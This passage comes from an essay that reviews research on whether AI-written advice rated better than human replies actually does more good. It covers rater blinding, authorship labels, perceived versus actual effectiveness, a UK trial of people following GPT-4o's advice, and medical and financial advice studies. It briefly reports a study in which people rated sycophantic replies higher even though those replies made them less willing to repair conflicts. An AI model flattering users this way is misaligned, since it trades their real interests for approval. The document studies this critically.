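The opposite happened when GPT-4 was compared with oncologists answering real patients. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients rated both sets of replies. When patients had asked for something to be explained, such as a scan, the panel trusted the two sources about equally. When patients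 had asked for help with treatment decisions, the panel found 93 per cent of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51 per cent of GPT-4's.

The two groups of raters also disagreed about empathy. For replies about treatment decisions, the shares rated "great" or "excellent" were:

| Raters | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
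| Cancer patients | 70% | 17% |

The professionals found the chatbot more empathetic than the doctors, while people with the disease found the doctors far more empathetic. Kumar and colleagues' raters, like the professionals, were judging what would feel supportive to somebody else. A gap this wide is unlikely on r/getdisciplined, where less is at stake. GPT-4 may also have seemed cold partly because Bai and colleagues gave it the patients' messages without the doctors' side of the conversation.

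### Raters who suspect a machine

Kumar and colleagues didn't mention AI until the raters had finished ranking. When then asked which replies an AI had written, raters flagged about a fifth of the human comments and far more of the models' replies, GPT-4o's somewhat more often than GPT-5's. Many raters could therefore recognize AI replies when asked, but the models' replies had still ranked higher.

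This could have distorted the rankings in either direction. Raters who distrust AI would have marked the models down, so the true lead would be larger, while those who like ChatGPT might have marked them up. Most of the raters used LLMs at least occasionally, but previous use had almost no effect on their ratings, apart from a borderline effect on clarity. This is some evidence against favouritism.

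The second study also suggests that suspicion of AI use and preference don't simply go together. GPT-5 had edited all four replies to each post, yet raters suspected AI use only about a quarter of the time in replies that GPT-4o had first written, and even less often in those that began as Reddit comments. The Reddit comments that GPT-5 had expanded most still ranked first for overall effectiveness.

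### What a label does to a rating

An experiment can show which way recognition pushes ratings by changing the stated author and leaving the text alone. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, did this with 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues' study. Each of 1,454 people imagined being the patient and read one answer, by either a physician or ChatGPT. The researchers told some people the truth about who had written it and others the opposite. The average ratings for quality, from 1 to 5, were:

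| Actual author | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| Physician | 3.10 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT's answers scored higher under either label, by 0.84 points when everyone believed a chatbot had written them and by 0.97 when everyone believed a physician had. With truthful labels, the lead fell to 0.72. Ratings of empathy and trust followed the same pattern. Knowing the source therefore reduced ChatGPT's lead, but the text of the answers had a much larger effect.

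The size of the label's effect is uncertain. Ruben and colleagues excluded about two-fifths of their recruits for misremembering the stated author or failing other checks. Twice as many people remained in the groups told "physician" as in those told "chatbot". If people were more likely to forget or disbelieve the chatbot label, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label.

Other experiments also found that people favoured AI advice less when they knew its source. The Wharton researchers asked a second set of nearly 650 people about the ethics column. Among those who hadn't yet seen any answers, 72 per cent did not prefer to get advice from an AI. After reading both answers, 53 per cent of those who knew which was the AI's did not prefer it, compared with 46 per cent of those who didn't know. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, naming the source also reduced GPT-4's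 lead over helpline volunteers.

Recognition therefore probably didn't create the models' lead on r/getdisciplined and may have reduced it. But the evidence is indirect, because Ruben and colleagues compared a chatbot with a physician, whose title commands respect. A stranger on Reddit has no such prestige, and raters may have marked down an untidy comment if they guessed that a stranger wrote it.

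### Measuring how well the blinding worked

Clinical trials have the same problem when patients guess whether they are taking the drug or the placebo. Researchers ask them to guess, with "don't know" as an option, and summarise the answers in a blinding index. A common version, which Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004, gives each group of patients its own figure:

index = share who guess correctly − share who guess wrongly

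The index is 1 if everyone is right, −1 if everyone is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equally common. Each source of advice would have its own index. If 50 per cent of raters thought that GPT-4o's replies came from an AI, 20 per cent thought they came from a person and 30 per cent didn't know, GPT-4o's index would be 0.3.

The index for human comments has to be read together with the index for the models. Kumar and colleagues' raters flagged about 20 per cent of the human comments. If every unflagged comment counts as a correct guess, the index for human comments is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which looks like poor blinding. But raters who flagged a random fifth of all replies would also score 0.6 for human comments, and they would score −0.6 for the models, giving a sum of zero. A sum well above zero indicates that raters could tell the difference. When replies are only flagged or unflagged,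 the sum is twice the difference between the flagging rate for model replies and the rate for human comments. The study also had no "don't know" option, so some of the unflagged replies were not guesses.

Researchers who ask raters to guess which replies came from AI need to be careful about when they ask. In drug trials, patients who get better tend to guess that they had the drug, so a correct guess can be a result of the treatment working. Similarly, a rater who admires a clear plan may conclude afterwards that only an AI would have written it. Asking before the ranking avoids this but makes all the raters think about AI as they rank. A separate panel of similar people could guess instead, without ranking anything. The researchers could then check whether the models' lead is any different on posts where that panel can't tell which replies came from AI.

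A rougher check would be to count, in Kumar and colleagues' released data, how often a model's reply beat the top-voted answer when the rater had flagged neither. If the models won about as often in those cases, recognition could hardly explain their lead. A smaller lead would be harder to interpret, because the model replies that raters didn't flag may also be the plainest and shortest.

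## Whether better-rated advice does more good

Even if Kumar and colleagues' raters agreed, judged the advice and not its polish, and were given a fair comparison, their preference would still be only a prediction about which advice would do more good for the people who had asked for help. Premise 4 is that such predictions tend to come true.

Psychologists test a prediction like this by measuring criterion validity, which is how closely a score agrees with a separately measured outcome that people care about, called the criterion. For example, a university can compare students' admissions test scores with their later grades. For advice, the score is perceived effectiveness and the criterion is actual effectiveness. The ranking on long-term benefit can't serve as the criterion because the raters only imagined that benefit.

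People given highly rated advice may not intend to follow it, may intend to but never do so, or may follow it and gain nothing. A rating could predict whether people intend to follow advice without predicting whether following it helps them.

### Word games and darts

In *Tips From the Top*, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2022) measured both how helpful people found advice and how much it helped them. Their studies had 8,693 participants. Most of the experiments used Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find words in a four-by-four grid of letters.

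*Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), describes the main test, in which 100 people played six rounds of a game and wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people then played, some with advice from a randomly chosen adviser and some without. Advice improved people's scores, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. The people who received the best players' advice still thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. An experiment with darts had similar results.

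To find out why, two assistants who didn't know the study's purpose scored the advice on seven properties, including how articulate, authoritative and actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that number didn't correlate with how much the advice actually helped.

GPT-4o's reply to the 31-year-old has the same advantage over the fitness-instructor answer, with five suggestions against one. Trying the extra suggestions might not have helped Kumar and colleagues' raters judge whether they were useful, because the players in Levari's experiments tried the advice they were given and still misjudged how useful it was. The players knew their own scores, but not what they would have scored with somebody else's advice. A man who starts going to the gym after reading GPT-4o's reply can't know what he would have done after reading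 the Reddit comment, so asking him whether the advice helped is not a good test either.

The experiments used a word game, though, which is very different from a career. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that players might have used more suggestions if they had had longer to absorb them. The experiments also tested advice on how to do something, which the researchers distinguish from advice on what to do. A billionaire may be bad at teaching people to invest but still have good tips on what to buy. "Become a fitness instructor" is advice on what to do, whereas many posters on r/getdisciplined already know what they should do and want to know how.

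### Picking the better of two messages

Health campaigns often show people several versions of a message, such as an anti-smoking advert, and use the one they rate as most persuasive. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages where both perceived and actual persuasiveness had been measured. The message that people judged more persuasive was in fact more persuasive in 58 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. With 151 comparisons the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 66 per cent.

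An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), had looked much more encouraging. It found an average correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it recommended. Many researchers took such correlations as support for choosing messages by their ratings.

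O'Keefe later argued that the correlations answer a different question. They show that *people* who rate a message highly tend to be more persuaded than other people. They don't show that *messages* with higher ratings persuade more than other messages. An invented example with two replies and six readers makes the difference clear:

| Reply | Reader's rating (1 to 7) | Days the reader kept to a routine |
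|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 18 |
| A | 5 | 12 |
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 8 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between ratings and the number of days readers kept to their routine is 0.88. But reply A has the higher average rating (5 against 4), and reply B's readers kept to their routine longer (an average of 14 days against 12), so anyone choosing by rating would pick the worse reply.

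One plausible cause of this pattern is that some people are readier to change than others. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker may find it stupid. The first smoker is more likely to quit even if the advert affects neither of them. Several studies have found that smokers who already wanted to quit gave such adverts higher ratings.

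Kumar and colleagues' rankings only compare replies with each other, so only evidence that compares messages can support them, and that evidence is weak. O'Keefe found an average correlation of about zero (−.05) across 35 studies between messages' ranks for perceived and actual persuasiveness.

### How often a useful rating gets a pair wrong

Even a rating that does track the effects of messages can be unreliable for choosing between two of them. If ratings and effects are both normally distributed, and their correlation across messages is r, the chance that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen messages is also the more effective one is

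1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.25 gives 58 per cent, 0.5 gives 67 per cent and 0.8 gives 80 per cent. A rating with a correlation of 0.5 would be a real help in cutting forty messages down to ten, but it would still choose the wrong one of two messages a third of the time. It would do worse than that if the two were close in quality.

The effect on a win rate can be large. Suppose that experts prefer the AI's reply on 80 per cent of posts, and that each of these preferences has a 58 per cent chance of identifying the more effective reply, whichever reply they prefer. The AI's reply would then be more effective on

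0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.55

of posts, or 55 per cent. The AI would still be ahead, but only just.

This calculation assumes that experts are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If they make mistakes mostly because they prefer long replies, and the AI usually writes the longer one, most of their mistakes favour the AI. Its replies could then be less effective than the human ones on most posts and still win 80 per cent of the rankings.

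There are also reasons to expect raters of advice to do better than 58 per cent. Two versions of a campaign message are probably more alike than a numbered plan and a single sentence, so the differences in their effects are harder to spot. Researchers also estimate a message's effect from a sample of people, so sometimes the judges will have been right and the estimate wrong. O'Keefe's figure is therefore a reason not to take premise 4 for granted, but it doesn't measure how often Kumar and colleagues' raters were right.

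### The defence of perceived effectiveness

Several researchers have defended the use of ratings. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, replied to O'Keefe that the record of actual campaigns supports it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* found that data on messages that appeal to fear were more consistent with perceived effectiveness causing persuasion than with the reverse. That would make ratings more than a by-product of persuasion, but it doesn't show that they can identify the more persuasive of two messages.

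In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (2024), Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues report a randomised trial with 1,514 American adolescents. Over three weeks, some watched adverts against vaping and others watched control videos. The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and by the last visit those who had seen the adverts were less susceptible to vaping than the control group. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) cites this trial as evidence against critics such as O'Keefe.

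It is only weak evidence against them, because the adverts were compared with control videos, not with other adverts. The ratings correctly predicted which of the two groups of videos would put adolescents off vaping, but that is more like telling advice from no advice than telling GPT-4o's advice from a Reddit commenter's.

In the trial, some ratings were more informative than others. Ma and colleagues asked adolescents whether the adverts might affect behaviour and whether they were the kind that people attend to and think about. Statistically, the first kind of rating accounted for the whole effect of the adverts on susceptibility to vaping, and the second for only a small part. Kumar and colleagues asked raters whether a reply was "likely to be effective", which is closer to the first kind. But the adolescents were the adverts' intended audience, while Kumar and colleagues' raters were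 guessing how advice would affect a stranger.

Instead of asking for opinions, campaigns can also show each message to a different randomly chosen group and then measure what those people think or intend to do. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, cite a later review of this method by O'Keefe. Differences in intentions pointed the same way as differences in behaviour in 94 per cent of comparisons, and differences in attitudes did so in 82 per cent.

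Tappin and Hewitt are more cautious about how well such tests predict effects outside a survey. Their best guess is a correlation of 0.5 between a message's effect in a survey and its effect in a real campaign, and they describe the evidence as thin. Even so, the contrast with 58 per cent suggests that researchers would learn more about advice by asking recipients what they will do now than by asking a panel which reply is better.

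### Good lectures and good learning

Teaching is a useful comparison because exams can measure how much students learned, and advice usually has no such test. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of a lecturer explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. The lecturer used the same script in two versions, standing upright, making eye contact and speaking fluently in one, and hunching over her notes and speaking haltingly in the other. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the other, but both groups remembered about the same amount when the researchers tested them about ten minutes later.

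In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues reported that students in an introductory physics course at Harvard preferred the method that taught them less. Half the class listened to a polished lecture while the other half worked through the same material in small groups with an instructor's help, and the two halves swapped methods for the next topic. After the group work, students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test but felt they had learned about half a standard deviation less. They seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they weren't learning.

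Ratings of advice on self-discipline could easily fail to match how much the advice helps. A reply that tells someone to do one dull task tonight and report back may work better than a pleasant overview of habits but be less enjoyable to read. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to sycophantic replies, but those replies made them less willing to repair a conflict.

Longer experience doesn't necessarily make such ratings more accurate. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalysed studies of large university courses in which several teachers taught separate classes that took the same exam. Earlier reviews had reported that students learned more from teachers with higher ratings. Uttl's team found that most of that link came from small studies with unusually strong results, and that the larger studies showed almost no link. These students had spent a whole term with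 the teacher they were rating, whereas Kumar and colleagues' raters spent a few minutes on each reply.

But an exam is only one way to judge teaching. A popular teacher may get students to choose more courses in the subject, which the exam wouldn't measure. Advice can also do good that a particular outcome measure misses, so researchers should justify their choice of outcome measure as carefully as their choice of rating.

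### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, has tested what happens to people who take an LLM's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants first filled in questionnaires about their well-being and answered questions about their choice of health, career or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

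In eight of the groups, participants discussed a problem in the area they had chosen. GPT-4o's instructions differed between these groups in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete actions, and included the participant's personal details and answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. A smaller model checked GPT-4o's messages and had it rewrite any that looked harmful. All participants knew they were talking to an LLM. About 95 per cent of them came back two to three weeks later.

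Of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice. The control group discussed hobbies and also received advice, which 59.5 per cent said they had followed. Giving GPT-4o people's personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, while the other two kinds of instruction made no reliable difference. People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Of those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent still followed the advice.

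The advice had no detectable effect on well-being beyond that of a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures, including mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group. At the follow-up, the estimated difference was −.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .04. Depression or anxiety became noticeably worse for about 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group.

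People who had followed GPT-4o's advice on a problem rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. This isn't good evidence that the advice worked, because people in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies showed the same pattern. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Or people who report following advice may also be inclined to report feeling better.

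In the trial, participants rated the advice immediately after the conversation on qualities such as how concrete, safe and valuable it was, but these ratings did not reliably predict who would follow it. Participants' stated intention to follow the advice did predict this, as did how surprising they found it, though more weakly. The analysis considered all these measures together, so concreteness, for example, may still have mattered by making people more willing to try the advice.

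### What the trial leaves open

GPT-4o gave the advice in every group, so the trial can't show whether a human adviser would have done better or worse. The control group also had a friendly conversation with GPT-4o, so the trial doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none. Experts helped to build the safety filter, but they rated a separate set of sample replies for harm and never judged the advice that participants received. As a result, nobody can check whether the advice that experts would have preferred did more good.

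The outcome measures have limits too. People self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. General well-being is also a demanding test of 20 minutes of advice. Someone who booked a dental appointment has gained something, but the benefit may not show up in questionnaires on mood and sleep within three weeks, and the benefits of a new career would take even longer to appear.

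The result still matters for premise 4. If discussing a problem with GPT-4o improves well-being no more than discussing a hobby, GPT-4o's advice and a Reddit commenter's probably differ little in their effect on well-being. GPT-4o can evidently win comparisons of advice in one setting and produce no measurable gain in well-being in another.

A newer Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), also compares AI only with AI. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or knew the person's answers to a survey, and others had no personal information. The trial mostly measured people's attitudes to the AI and their willingness to confide in it, not whether their relationships improved.

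### When good answers don't reach the user

Medical questions can have agreed answers, so researchers can measure how much a model knows separately from how much its users gain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and say what condition might be involved and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and let the others use any source they liked.

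When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent on average. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the people without an assigned model. In their summary, the researchers conclude more bluntly that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

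According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return.

Doctors who read the models' answers to the full descriptions would have been right to rate them highly, at least for naming the condition, but wrong to infer that people with access to the models would make better decisions. Kumar and colleagues' raters were in a similar position because they saw only the finished post and reply, not what the poster had left out or how he would interpret the reply.

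The gap is probably narrower on r/getdisciplined. People there describe their problems at some length, and "ring an old friend" is easier to understand than a list of possible diagnoses. The three models are also old now, and a newer one that asked about missing symptoms might help people much more. On the other hand, participants in the medical experiment only had to choose the right answer, while someone who asks for advice on discipline has to act on it for months.

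### Financial advice and a computed standard

For some kinds of advice, researchers can work out a standard in advance instead of asking a panel. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a person's financial life from age 22, with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. Given assumptions about how patient people are and how much they dislike risk, the model calculates how much they should spend, save and invest each year.

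The researchers then asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice throughout their lives. Each simulated person got new advice every year, based on a real participant's request but with the simulated person's current income and savings filled in.

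Following GPT-5.2's advice would bring most people closer to the standard than their current behaviour does. Almost everyone over 30 would have sizeable savings, and more than 99 per cent would own shares, mostly through diversified funds. But people who followed the advice would cut their spending too sharply after losing their jobs, even when they had savings to draw on, and would spend too little in retirement.

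A panel of readers might well miss these faults. Advice to cut back after losing a job sounds responsible, and a reader would have to calculate to see that it wastes part of the benefit of having saved. Researchers can use a computed standard to find such errors in sensible, well-written replies and to trace their causes. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a detailed one that mentioned financial theory, GPT-5.2's spending advice moved closer to the standard, so some of the fault lay in what people had asked.

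The standard depends on assumptions that may not fit everyone. A retired person who spends little, for example, may want to leave money to their children. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice, though one of the main reasons advice fails is that they don't. And improving on people's current behaviour is easier than improving on a good human adviser or a top-voted comment on a personal finance forum. Nobody has a comparable model of how a lonely 31-year-old should spend the next year, so evaluating advice for someone like him requires outcomes from real people.

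### A trial of the two replies

Nobody seems to have randomly given people either a top-voted answer or an AI's reply to their own problem and then followed them for months. Such a trial could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who want help with self-discipline, leaving out anyone in crisis. Each person writes a post and names a goal that someone else could check, such as going to the gym three times a week or applying for five jobs a month.
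2. Put each post on a forum where volunteers reply and vote, but which the person who wrote it can't see. After two days, take the top-voted answer and have an AI reply to the same post.
3. Ask at least ten experts per post which reply is better, without telling them who wrote which. Record their choices before anyone receives a reply.
4. Send each person one of the two replies, chosen at random, or no reply until the trial is over. Everyone agrees beforehand that their reply may come from a person or an AI.
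5. Ask what they intend to do on the same day, what they have done after a month, and how they are getting on after six months.

Comparing the people who got advice with the group that got no reply shows whether either kind of advice does any good. Where possible, progress towards the goal should be measured with records such as gym visits, because someone who liked a reply may exaggerate how much it helped. The analysis should include people who ignored their reply, because the good that advice does depends partly on whether people follow it.

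This design separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the AI's advice does more good on average, and whether experts can tell where it does. For the people who received a reply, the researchers would estimate

outcome = a + b × AI + c × preference + d × (AI × preference)

Here AI is 1 for people who got the AI's reply and 0 for those who got the top-voted answer. Preference is the share of experts who chose the AI's reply for that post, minus one half. The coefficient b is the AI's advantage on posts where the experts were evenly split, and d is how much that advantage grows as more of them prefer the AI's reply.

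If premise 4 is true, d should be above zero. Suppose b is 0 and d is 0.4 standard deviations. On a post where 90 per cent of experts preferred the AI's reply, that reply would lead to an outcome 0.16 standard deviations better than the top-voted answer would. Where only 30 per cent preferred it, the outcome would be 0.08 standard deviations worse. Experts' preferences would then be a useful guide to which reply to send. If d were zero and b were clearly positive, the AI's advice would do more good on average, but experts' preferences wouldn't show which posts it helped with most.

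The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects of the two replies. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 in each group, or 4,800 in total including the group that gets no reply, and more to allow for people who drop out over six months. Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller difference is more realistic for general well-being, though the difference may be larger for goals that people set themselves. With enough money, a fourth group could read the whole forum thread.
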